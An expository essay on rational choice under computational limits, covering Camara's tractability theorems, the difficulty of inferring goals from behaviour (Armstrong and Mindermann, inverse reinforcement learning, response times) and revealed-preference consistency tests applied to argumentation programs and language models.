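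Camara's first theorem connects this habit to computation. Assume that P ≠ NP, the famous conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution. If an agent is rational and tractable and treats its n decisions as interchangeable, its utility function must have the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with such a function loses nothing by bracketing narrowly, so it chooses as a narrow bracketer would. For an investor who cares only about total income, f has to be a straight line, so the investor is indifferent to risk. An earlier version of the work, *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), gives the example of an insurer that decides which contracts to accept and dislikes risk to its total profit. The insurer can't always find the best set of contracts in a reasonable time, even though it is free to accept or reject each one.

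The proof shows that an agent with any other interchangeable utility function could solve a logic puzzle that computer scientists believe to be hard. The fruit eater's utility function gives the simplest version:

1. The puzzle, MAX 2-SAT, has a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". The task is to decide which letters are true so as to meet as many conditions as possible.
2. For each condition, create one possible state of the world. All the states are equally likely.
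3. For each letter, offer the agent two bets. The "true" bet pays 1 in every state whose condition is met if the letter is true. The "false" bet pays 1 in every state whose condition is met if the letter is false.
4. The agent's utility is 1 in a state if at least one of its bets pays, which happens exactly when its choices meet that state's condition. Its expected utility is therefore the fraction of conditions met.
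5. The choices that maximise expected utility also solve the puzzle. If the agent could always find them quickly, it could solve every such puzzle quickly, and P would equal NP.

The theorem doesn't explain Tversky and Kahneman's result by itself. Their subjects had two decisions and four combinations, few enough for anyone to check. Computational limits could explain the result only if people acquired the habit of making each decision separately in situations with many more decisions, and then applied it where they didn't need it.

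### Bracketing with a few connections

Most decisions aren't interchangeable. In one of Camara's examples, someone decides where to live and what to buy. Petrol is more useful in Los Angeles and snow boots in Chicago, but the value of the petrol doesn't depend directly on the boots. She can work out the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city. With two cities and 20 products that she either buys or doesn't, this takes 80 small evaluations, compared with about two million if she checked every combination.

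Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing. They work when the utility function doesn't connect too many decisions with one another. These connections form a graph, with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that the agent can't evaluate separately. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, each joined to all the others, that can be left after deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If utility is a nonlinear function of total income, every decision has a line to every other, so the Hadwiger number is n and the function isn't Hadwiger separable.

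Camara's third theorem is that an agent can maximise a Hadwiger separable function in reasonable time if the utility of each outcome is easy to calculate. The second theorem is the converse, that a rational and tractable agent must have a Hadwiger separable function. It relies on the non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve another logic puzzle, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the algorithm gets help that depends only on the size of the puzzle.

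That conjecture is false. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables and m conditions in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a second refutation. Since neither algorithm needs any outside help, the non-uniform hypothesis fails as well.

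Camara's second theorem has therefore lost its support, but it may still be true, as Fortnow notes of all the results that relied on the hypothesis. Part of the theorem still holds under the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, even with a polynomial amount of help that depends only on the size of the puzzle (NP ⊄ P/poly). Under this assumption, the Hadwiger number of a rational and tractable agent's utility function can't grow as fast as any fixed power of n, such as √n. The question remains open for functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

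The new algorithm makes no practical difference to an insurer or an investor. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

P ≠ NP is still open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November, but he still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture. Five days later, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, Basu and Sabin (2026) still discussed what would happen if AI solved P versus NP.

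### Doing well without a utility function

Suppose a firm can't exactly maximise its objective in a reasonable time. It could still satisfy all the axioms by maximising a different utility function, one that it can maximise in that time. Camara's fourth theorem shows how badly this can turn out. The example below adapts the construction in the proof to a fleet of courier vans.

The firm has 100 vans in a city with 102 districts. Tomorrow one district will have a rush of orders, and each district is equally likely to be the one. Van 1 can wait in district 1, van 2 in district 2, and so on, or any van can wait at a central depot, from which it can serve districts 101 and 102. The value to the firm is the square root of the number of vans that can serve the rush, so one van is worth 1 and 100 vans are worth 10.

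| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| All 100 vans at the depot | 2/102 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Every van in its own district | 100/102 × 1 = 0.98 |
| One van at the depot and 99 in their own districts | 101/102 × 1 = 0.99 |

A narrow bracketer sends every van to the depot, because each van considered separately has two chances of being useful there and only one in its own district. The bracketer gets about 20% of the best possible value, and would get about 2% with 10,000 vans.

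The firm could use a greedy algorithm, which places the vans one at a time, taking account of the vans it has already placed and ignoring the rest. The first van goes to the depot. A second van at the depot would add only √2 − 1, or about 0.41, in each of two districts, while in its own district it adds 1. So the second van and all the others stay in their own districts. In this case the greedy algorithm finds the best plan. Camara proves that it always gets at least half of the best possible value if the objective has diminishing returns and never falls when a result improves.

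More generally, the theorem shows that if NP ⊄ P/poly, then for some objectives the worst-case share of the optimum achieved by any rational and tractable rule falls to zero as n grows. For the same objectives, a tractable rule that violates the axioms always gets at least half of the optimum. The square root of total income is one such objective. Camara calls the result a choice trilemma because an agent can be any two of rational, tractable and close to optimal, but not all three.

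The printed proof has a problem. It uses tractability only once, to show that the agent evaluates many of its decisions separately, and for this step it cites the second theorem. As printed, it therefore depends on the refuted hypothesis, although the theorem's own statement does not mention it. The weaker result that survives seems to be enough to repair it:

1. If NP ⊄ P/poly, the Hadwiger number of the agent's utility function can't stay above √n for all large n. So there are arbitrarily large values of n for which it is below √n.
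2. For those values of n, the agent evaluates a group of at least about √n decisions separately from one another, apart from a logarithmic factor.
3. Apply the van construction to that group. The agent's share of the optimum is then very small, and it approaches zero as the group grows.
4. The worst-case share can't rise as n increases, because a menu with few real decisions is also a menu with many decisions, most of which have only one option. So the share falls to zero overall.

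Unlike Camara's original proof, this argument gives no definite rate for the decline. It isn't in the 2021 paper, which Camara lists as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Which axiom has to go?

An agent can violate the expected utility axioms and still choose consistently across menus. The greedy algorithm gives the first decision absolute priority over the second, the second over the third, and so on. Its choices can therefore fit a complete ranking of the options, just as a dictionary ranks words by their first letter, then their second. But it violates the Archimedean axiom, because no improvement in a later decision can make up for the slightest loss in an earlier one. So the fourth theorem does not by itself show that a firm has to be inconsistent to do well.

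Some of the better methods are inconsistent. One of Camara's rules computes two plans, one from the greedy algorithm and one from any rational, tractable rule, and takes whichever is better by the firm's objective. The result is never worse than the rational rule's plan and is strictly better on some menus. But the combined rule violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a version of the consistency condition. Another method makes some choices at random. For the fruit eater's objective, it guarantees about 63% of the optimum, compared with 50% for the greedy algorithm.

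The argument about the robot with two inspections also applies to the fleet. The firm can quickly work out which of two complete plans is better, since it has only two to evaluate. If it always gets these comparisons right, the only plan it can consistently choose from a full menu is the best one. But if P ≠ NP, finding the best plan on every menu cannot be done in a reasonable time for the square-root objective. A firm that chooses correctly from every pair and takes a reasonable time on every menu must therefore make some inconsistent choices.

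In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers two common objections. The first is that people aren't Turing machines. Camara replies that the theorems assume only that people can't solve fundamentally hard problems quickly. If someone could make the choices that the theory rules out, scientists could use those choices to solve those problems.

The second objection is that the theory considers only the worst case. Suppose an algorithm solves 99% of menus in a minute and takes a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop after a minute and choose something reasonable. Camara agrees, but points out that this person is no longer rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. On this view, the definition of tractability is fine, but the definition of rationality is too strict.

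That answer works for the first theorem but less well for the fourth, which also measures performance by the worst case. Bounded optimality depends on the average score, so if menus like the one with the vans are rare, the best program for a particular machine may well satisfy every axiom. The rule that takes the better of two plans does at least as well as the rational rule on every menu, and therefore on average, but it has to compute both plans and compare them. Computer scientists can ignore that extra work if they care only about whether the running time is polynomial, but it matters for a robot that must decide before the light changes.

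### Why finite data may show nothing

In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011), Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman had reached a very different conclusion about consumers who buy goods within a budget. As Camara summarises their result, if some utility function fits a finite set of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. Camara calls tractability "toothless" in that setting because it rules out no behaviour that economists could otherwise explain.

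For goods that people can buy in any quantity, this follows from an older theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. If a consumer's purchases fit any utility function that always values more of a good, they also fit one that is the minimum of several linear functions, one for each observed purchase. A computer can quickly maximise such a function within a budget using linear programming.

The two results are compatible. Echenique and colleagues start from a finite list of purchases under certainty, while Camara considers what an agent would do on every possible menu of risky options. An algorithm can handle a finite list of menus by memorising the answers, so limits on computation have no effect unless the agent must also choose from new menus.

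The results also answer different questions. Echenique and colleagues let the economist choose the utility function and require only that it fit. A robot's designer doesn't have that freedom, because the performance measure is already fixed. A robot that consistently maximises an easier function instead may do as badly as the firm that sends all its vans to the depot.

### Preference reversals in people and animals

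Adding an option to a menu can change which of the other options people prefer. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016), Andrew Howes and colleagues argue that such reversals need not be mistakes. They assume that a person can make only noisy calculations of what each option is worth and noisy observations of which option is better on each feature. An added option gives the person something new to compare the others with, and this can change which choice has the highest expected value.

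Suppose the values of options A and D are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person who knows nothing else about A should expect it to be worth 0.5. She has looked briefly at option B and expects it to be worth 0.55, so she should choose B if the menu has only A and B. If D is added, she can't tell what D is worth, but she can see that A is better than D. The better of two such values averages 2/3, so she should now expect A to be worth more than B and switch to A. Adding D changes her choice, even though she never chooses D, because comparing A with D gives her information about A.

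The reliability of this inference depends on how D was chosen. If a shop stocks D precisely because it is worse than A, she learns nothing about A's value from seeing that A beats D. A is still worth 0.5 on average, and switching to it leaves her 0.05 worse off. This may explain the baked beans experiment, since any small can at that price would have made the large one look good by comparison. A shopper who follows a rule that generally works well can therefore lose out when a seller chooses the options.

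Animals can reverse their preferences for a different reason. In the 2014 work by McNamara and colleagues that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, the food in front of an animal is a clue to what the animal will find next.

An example with invented numbers shows how an option that the animal never eats can affect its choice. A bird can catch a large insect, which provides 10 units of food and takes 10 minutes, or eat a seed, which provides 4 units and takes 1 minute. It could otherwise find 1 unit of food per minute in a rich area, or 0.2 units per minute in a poor one. Berries grow only in rich areas, and each provides 2 units and takes 1 minute. To compare the options, the bird has to subtract from each one the food it could have found elsewhere in the same time.

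| Option | Net gain in a poor area (no berries) | Net gain in a rich area (berries) |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Seed | 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Berry | not available | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The bird should take the insect when it sees only the insect and the seed, but take the seed when it also sees a berry. Always taking the insect would lose it 3 units each time it was in a rich area, and always taking the seed would lose it 4.2 units each time it was in a poor one.

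Relabelling the options, as with the diner and the lobster, would make the bird's choices consistent. The bird gets the most food either way, as long as the berries remain a reliable sign. An experimenter who scattered berries in a poor area could make it give up the insect for the seed and lose 4.2 units each time.

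## Can an observer tell an agent's goals from its limits?

Someone who saw only that the bird gave up the insect for the seed would have to guess that it was maximising its food, because that goal is given in the example and can't be determined from the bird's behaviour alone. A designer specifies a performance measure and works out what the agent should do, while an economist infers what people want from what they do. A machine that assists people has to make the same kind of inference as the economist, even though a designer built it. When a courier always takes the tunnel, her route planner should keep suggesting it if she likes it, but mention the bridge if she has overlooked it.

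If the observer can assume that the courier always picks what she likes best, the observer can infer her ranking from her choices. But if unknown limits can keep her from doing so, the observer has to infer both her ranking and her limits from the same choices.

### Listing every explanation

Many different preferences may fit a person's choices, even when an economist knows what kind of limit the person has. Akgün and Gerasimou count these preferences with constraint programming, a method for finding every combination of values that meets a set of conditions. The economist specifies the unknowns, such as the two criteria in shortlisting, and the conditions that each observed choice places on them. A program called a solver then alternates between inference, which rules out values that can't be part of any solution, and search, which tries a value and backtracks if it leads to a contradiction.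 Without inference, a computer would have to check about 7.2 million pairs of criteria to test shortlisting on one person's choices among four options, and about 630 million combinations to test limited attention.

The courier's cyclical choices (bridge over tunnel, tunnel over ring road, ring road over bridge, and the bridge when all three are open) show how the method works. Suppose that she shortlists:

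1. There are 26 ways in which her first criterion could compare at least one pair of routes. A route that she chooses can't have lost to another open route, so her choices rule out most of these. Only three remain: the tunnel beats the ring road, the bridge beats the tunnel, or both.
2. Search eliminates the case in which only the bridge beats the tunnel. With all three routes open, the bridge and the ring road would then reach the second stage, and she would take the ring road, as she does when only those two are open.
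3. If only the tunnel beats the ring road, her second criterion must put the ring road above the bridge and the bridge above the tunnel. It can rank the tunnel and the ring road either way or not compare them, which makes three explanations.
4. If both comparisons belong to the first criterion, the second only has to put the ring road above the bridge. Each of the other two pairs can go in three ways, which makes nine.

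Her choices therefore have 12 explanations under shortlisting, 11 under limited attention, and 6 under overwhelming choice, the model in which people overlook options on crowded menus. The only preference common to all the limited-attention explanations is for the bridge over the tunnel, which Masatlioglu and colleagues' rule already implied. The only preference common to all the overwhelming-choice explanations is for the ring road over the bridge.

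Many of these explanations differ only in details, so Akgün and Gerasimou keep the ones closest to ordinary rational choice. They discard an attention explanation if the courier notices more routes on some menus, and no fewer on any, under another explanation with the same ranking. For shortlisting, they prefer criteria that compare more pairs. In the example, this leaves three explanations under each attention model, one for each possible ranking, and the economist still doesn't know which route the courier likes best.

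### What the method finds in human choices

Akgün and Gerasimou apply the method to two experiments that the economist Paola Manzini ran on a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from all 11 menus that contained at least two of four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus of two, four or five ponchos. A single ranking fits the choices of 195 people in the dress experiment and 169 in the poncho experiment, leaving the choices of 82 and 167 people for the other models to explain.

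A model that fits nearly everyone may do so because it would fit almost anything. To check this, Akgün and Gerasimou also tested the models on 10,000 sets of random choices for each experiment.

| Model | Dresses: people fitted | Dresses: random choices fitted | Ponchos: people fitted | Ponchos: random choices fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
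| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

Limited attention fits everyone's choices in the poncho experiment, but this is no evidence for the model, because it also fits every set of random choices. Nobody chose from menus of three ponchos, so an economist can assume whatever the model needs about what people would have noticed there. Shortlisting fits few people's choices, but it fits people's choices about 4 times as often as random ones in the dress experiment and about 32 times as often in the poncho experiment. Which model looks best depends on whether the economist compares these two rates by their difference or their ratio.

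The selection criteria rule out most explanations in the dress experiment. Limited attention has an average of 1,932 explanations for each person whose choices it fits, and the criteria reduce this average to 8. For two people, only one explanation is left. The averages fall from 664 to 11 for overwhelming choice and from 768 to 32 for shortlisting. In the poncho experiment, limited attention still has about 79 explanations per person after selection.

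The economist can get a clearer answer from a cruder method, which is to find the ranking that fits as many of a person's choices as possible and treat the rest as mistakes. People whom no ranking fits exactly have only about 1.5 best-fitting rankings on average, usually with one or two mistakes. For 68% of these people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment, random choices would rarely fit a ranking as closely. An economist who wants to advise them may therefore learn more from a model that gets a few of their choices wrong than from one that explains them all. The advice depends on the assumption that the exceptions really are mistakes.

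Counting mistakes can also be much harder than testing for an exact fit. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, study surveys in which each person answers the same questions several times under different budgets. They give a fast way to test whether all the answers fit a utility function with a single ideal point. For 10 questions and 20 rounds, the test considers at most 440 patterns instead of about a million. But they prove that finding the largest share of answers that fit such a function is NP-hard, so no fast method can always do it unless P = NP.

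Perfectly consistent choices don't reveal what a person wants either. Suppose someone always picks whichever available dress comes first on a certain list. The list may be her preference ranking, or she may notice only that one dress each time. In the second case, removing a dress she doesn't notice leaves her attention unchanged, which is the condition for an attention filter. Since she never compares two dresses, every possible ranking fits her choices.

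### Any goal fits any behaviour

So far, the economist has assumed a particular kind of limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives how much each action in each situation is worth to her. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes.

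Suppose the observer already knows π completely and is looking for a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is possible. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. They also give three pairs that fit any person at all:

1. The planner always produces π, and every reward is zero. The person wants nothing.
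2. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do what she does.
3. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. She always does the worst thing possible by her own standards.

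Brännström and colleagues' filters can fit every agent function for much the same reason.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For instance, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer watches a rational agent in more environments. The ambiguity between goals and limits remains, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and would learn nothing from watching more.

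An assistant that cannot tell a person's goals from their limits can serve that person badly. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have achieved for the person and the reward it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

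### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. They argue that this favours the wrong pairs:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little extra code, so any pair that produces π must be at least about as complicated as π itself.
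2. Each of the three pairs above adds only a few lines of code to π.
3. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If p and R fit the courier, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the program's length. The courier could therefore like short journeys and be good at finding them, or like long journeys and always choose the opposite of what she wants. An assistant that accepted the second account would choose long routes for her.

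Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in the argument. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated than the three above. They expect this because a realistic account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But even if the reasonable pair turned out to be the simplest, its mirror image would be about equally simple.

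The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People nevertheless often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. So the theorem doesn't rule out inferring what someone wants, but the observer must first assume something about her.

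### Assuming that people choose nearly optimally

The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers use this assumption. The two groups developed their methods separately but arrived at nearly the same formula, which has the form of Matějka and McKay's without the weights. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's expected value, including its later effects, and σ is the amount of noise. Economists say a person always chooses what is best for her, but her choices look random because she knows things economists can't observe. Machine-learning researchers usually get the randomness by adding a reward for varying one's actions.

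The assumption can be good enough for practical use. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used data from 110 million trips to learn what travellers want, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

However, noise is a poor model of mistakes that people repeat. Suppose the courier's phone lists the tunnel first, so she takes it on 95 of 100 mornings when the bridge would be ten minutes faster. The formula implies that the tunnel is worth about 2.9σ more to her than the bridge, because she takes it 19 times as often and exp(2.9) is about 19. A route planner that used this estimate would keep recommending the slower route, and another year of observing the same habit would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

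### Response times and ratings

If noise can take any form, the option someone chooses most often may not be the one she prefers on average. Suppose the tunnel is worth 1 more than the bridge to the courier on 60% of mornings, and the bridge is worth 3 more on the other 40%. She takes the tunnel more often, although the bridge is worth 0.6 more on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show that response times can resolve this ambiguity. If the courier decides faster when the difference is larger, she will choose the bridge faster than the tunnel, which suggests that her preference for the bridge is stronger.

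The drift-diffusion model from psychology makes this precise. Evidence for one option or the other builds up noisily over time, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. Let r be the difference in value between the options. With a threshold of 1 and time in arbitrary units, the model used in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the following results.

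| r | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by almost a third. An observer who has only the choices therefore needs a great many of them to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. An observer who also has response times can score each choice of the better option as 1 and each choice of the other as −1. The average score divided by the average response time is exactly r.

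If the observer doesn't know how cautious the person is, the threshold is an unknown number a, and Sawarni and colleagues' method recovers only r/a. This is enough to compare the strengths of one person's preferences, but not to compare them with someone else's.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested a similar method on an experiment in which people chose between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each person and used it to predict 40 more, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and changed the estimated goals. People appeared to care more about later rewards than they did when the estimates used choices alone.

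Developers of language models could also use the time people take to choose, because they train many models on people's choices between two responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use these times to estimate the average preference of a mixed group without knowing who made which choice. It notes that the standard datasets don't record the times yet, although doing so would be easy. The times can be hard to interpret because some responses take longer to read than others.

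These methods still rely on an assumption about the planner, that people choose faster when they care more. A courier who takes the tunnel out of habit also decides quickly, so an observer using these methods would mistake her habit for a strong preference.

An observer can also use what people say as evidence. Echenique and colleagues describe experiments in which people rate foods before choosing between them. If someone then picks the food she rated lower, the observer can count this as a mistake, but only by assuming that the ratings express what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

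### Inferring how long someone thinks

Another approach replaces random noise with a limit on computation. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that a person runs a known search method but stops after some number of steps, called the budget. The paper estimates the budget and the person's goal together.

Suppose someone in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, and the blue star when the path to the orange one is equally long but harder to find. The noise model can't explain this, because in that model only the value of each action matters, not how hard that value is to work out. A person who looks only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

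The method needs a search that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The computer can then run the search once, up to the largest budget, and record what the person would have done with each smaller budget.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each method. Where they tried several versions of a method, it shows the highest score.

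| Task | What the model predicts | Inferred budget | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with simulated agents | next step | 44 | 20 |
| Describing colours to a partner | the colour the speaker meant | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Chess | a person's next move | 44.17 | 43.84 |

The maze result is the most impressive, but it is also the easiest test because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour with the same search method that their model assumes. Even so, the model recovered the budgets almost perfectly but the goals less accurately, and the researchers suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards.

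In the colour task, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. The budget represents how far the speaker reasons about how the partner will interpret the words. Inferring the budget hardly improved the predictions. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the games by difficulty instead of by the players' skill, the noise model did better than the budget model, scoring 83.5 against 82.7.

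The chess results are better evidence that the budgets measure something real. The alternative model here varied how much the search explored, not how long it ran. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player was trying to win. If a mother deliberately played badly to let her son win, the model would probably assign her a small budget, as if she had hardly thought about her moves.

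### Looking inside and changing the situation

If the agent is a program, an observer may be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. She may want to win his money, or want him to win so that he will like her. In one program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from how confident Bob seems and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, one to win and the other to lose. Reading the code would show which program she is running only if the observer knew what its variables stood for. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and human brains don't have labeled variables at all.

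An observer can also change a person's limits and see whether her choices change, as Banovetz and Oprea did when they let a computer keep track of past events. If the courier switches to the bridge after seeing a map of all three routes, she had probably overlooked the bridge. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the observer still has to assume that the map changed what she knew and not what she wanted, because π already includes what she does with and without the map. This assumption seems safe for a plain map.

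It is less safe when the machine tries to influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. The purchases could be explained equally well by the advertisements making people act against their own preferences. A route planner has the same problem if it recommends the bridge to test whether the courier had overlooked it, since she may take the bridge only because the planner told her to.

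## How do artificial agents score on consistency and on success?

An observer can check whether an agent's choices are consistent without knowing what the agent wants. To score its success, the observer also needs a performance measure, which the agent's behaviour doesn't supply. Researchers therefore rarely test the same system for both consistency and success.

### Consistency in argumentation programs

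For some programs, a proof can settle whether their choices are consistent. One example is abstract argumentation, a method of automated reasoning that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. The program receives a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It disregards what the arguments are about and uses a rule, called a semantics, to work out which ones to accept. Under Dung's "preferred" semantics, an acceptable set meets three conditions:

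- No argument in the set attacks another.
- If an outside argument attacks a member of the set, some member attacks it in return.
- No larger set that includes this one meets the first two conditions.

Kampik and Nieves treat the accepted set as the program's choice from a menu of all possible sets. With two arguments, a and b, the menu has four options: accept neither, only a, only b, or both. Their main example adds a third argument:

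1. At first, a attacks b and nothing attacks a. The program accepts a.
2. Someone adds c, which attacks a. The existing argument b attacks c, so the attacks now form a cycle.
3. To accept a, the program needs an answer to c. Only b attacks c, but a attacks b, so the program can't accept both. The same problem rules out b and c.
4. The program accepts nothing.

The program could have accepted nothing from the first menu, but it chose *a*. It now accepts nothing from a larger menu, so it violates the consistency condition. Kampik and Nieves derive a version of this condition for argumentation, which they call reference independence. If a program accepts none of the newly added arguments, it should accept the same set as before, provided that the attacks among the old arguments haven't changed. Kampik and Nieves prove that all the semantics in Dung's original paper violate this principle, as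 do most of the later ones they examine.

In the cycle, the program accepts a when it has only a and b, b when it has only b and c, and c when it has only a and c. This is the same pattern as the courier's choices between pairs of routes, so no single answer for all three arguments can be consistent with every pair, unless the program accepts arguments that attack each other. Under a semantics called CF2, there are three acceptable answers: a alone, b alone or c alone. One of them always matches the earlier choice, which is enough to satisfy a weaker version of the principle.

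Whether the violation does harm depends on what the arguments represent. Kampik gives a business example in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020). An adviser recommends launching product a, which should outsell product b. The research department then develops product c, which customers prefer to a, although they prefer b to c. The program now recommends launching nothing. If all three products would make a profit, this is the worst advice by the firm's measure. But if the arguments were conflicting reports about a patient, accepting none of them until more evidence arrived could be sensible. Kampik and Nieves don't claim that every application should satisfy the principle.

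Kampik proposes to repair this by adding an artificial argument that attacks c, recalculating the accepted set and then removing the artificial argument. This restores the recommendation to launch a. However, if the firm had started with b and c and added a later, the same method would have kept b. The advice would therefore depend on the order in which the products were added, and the repair does not identify which one would earn the most.

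### Contradictions under a budget

Researchers can prove little about a large language model's choices, so they have to sample them. They often borrow a test from economics in which the agent repeatedly spends a budget on two goods while the prices change, for example €12 a day on apples and bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
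| Monday | €2 | €1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | €9 |
| Tuesday | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | €9 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had €3 left for more food, so her choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday her choice implies the opposite. Contradictions can also involve a chain of several baskets, and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out both kinds. By Afriat's theorem, choices that satisfy GARP fit some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

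Researchers measure the size of a contradiction with the critical cost efficiency index. They count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and lower e until the contradictions disappear. The shopper's other basket cost 9/12 of her budget on both days, so her index is 0.75. If one of the two costs had been €11, the index would be 11/12, or about 0.92, because dropping one comparison is enough to remove the contradiction.

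An index of 1 usually means that the choices contain no contradiction. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that an exception can arise when another basket would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one. He proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem if the agent spends its whole budget and decides each round separately.

### How language models score

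Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now long out of date. The model made 25 choices in each of four areas: risky investments, payments now or later, sharing money with a stranger, and food. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times. As Andrews reports, the average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in similar experiments. But the model became significantly less consistent when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also became less consistent when it had to choose from a list of 11 options.

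In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined such effects in four later models. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. In the risk task, a random draw decided which account paid out. In the sharing task, one account belonged to the model and the other to a stranger. The standard version presented the rounds one at a time and let the model choose any split. One variation put all 25 rounds in a single prompt, and another offered 21 fixed options per round. The table gives the average index over 100 runs.

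| Model and task | One at a time | All at once | Fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
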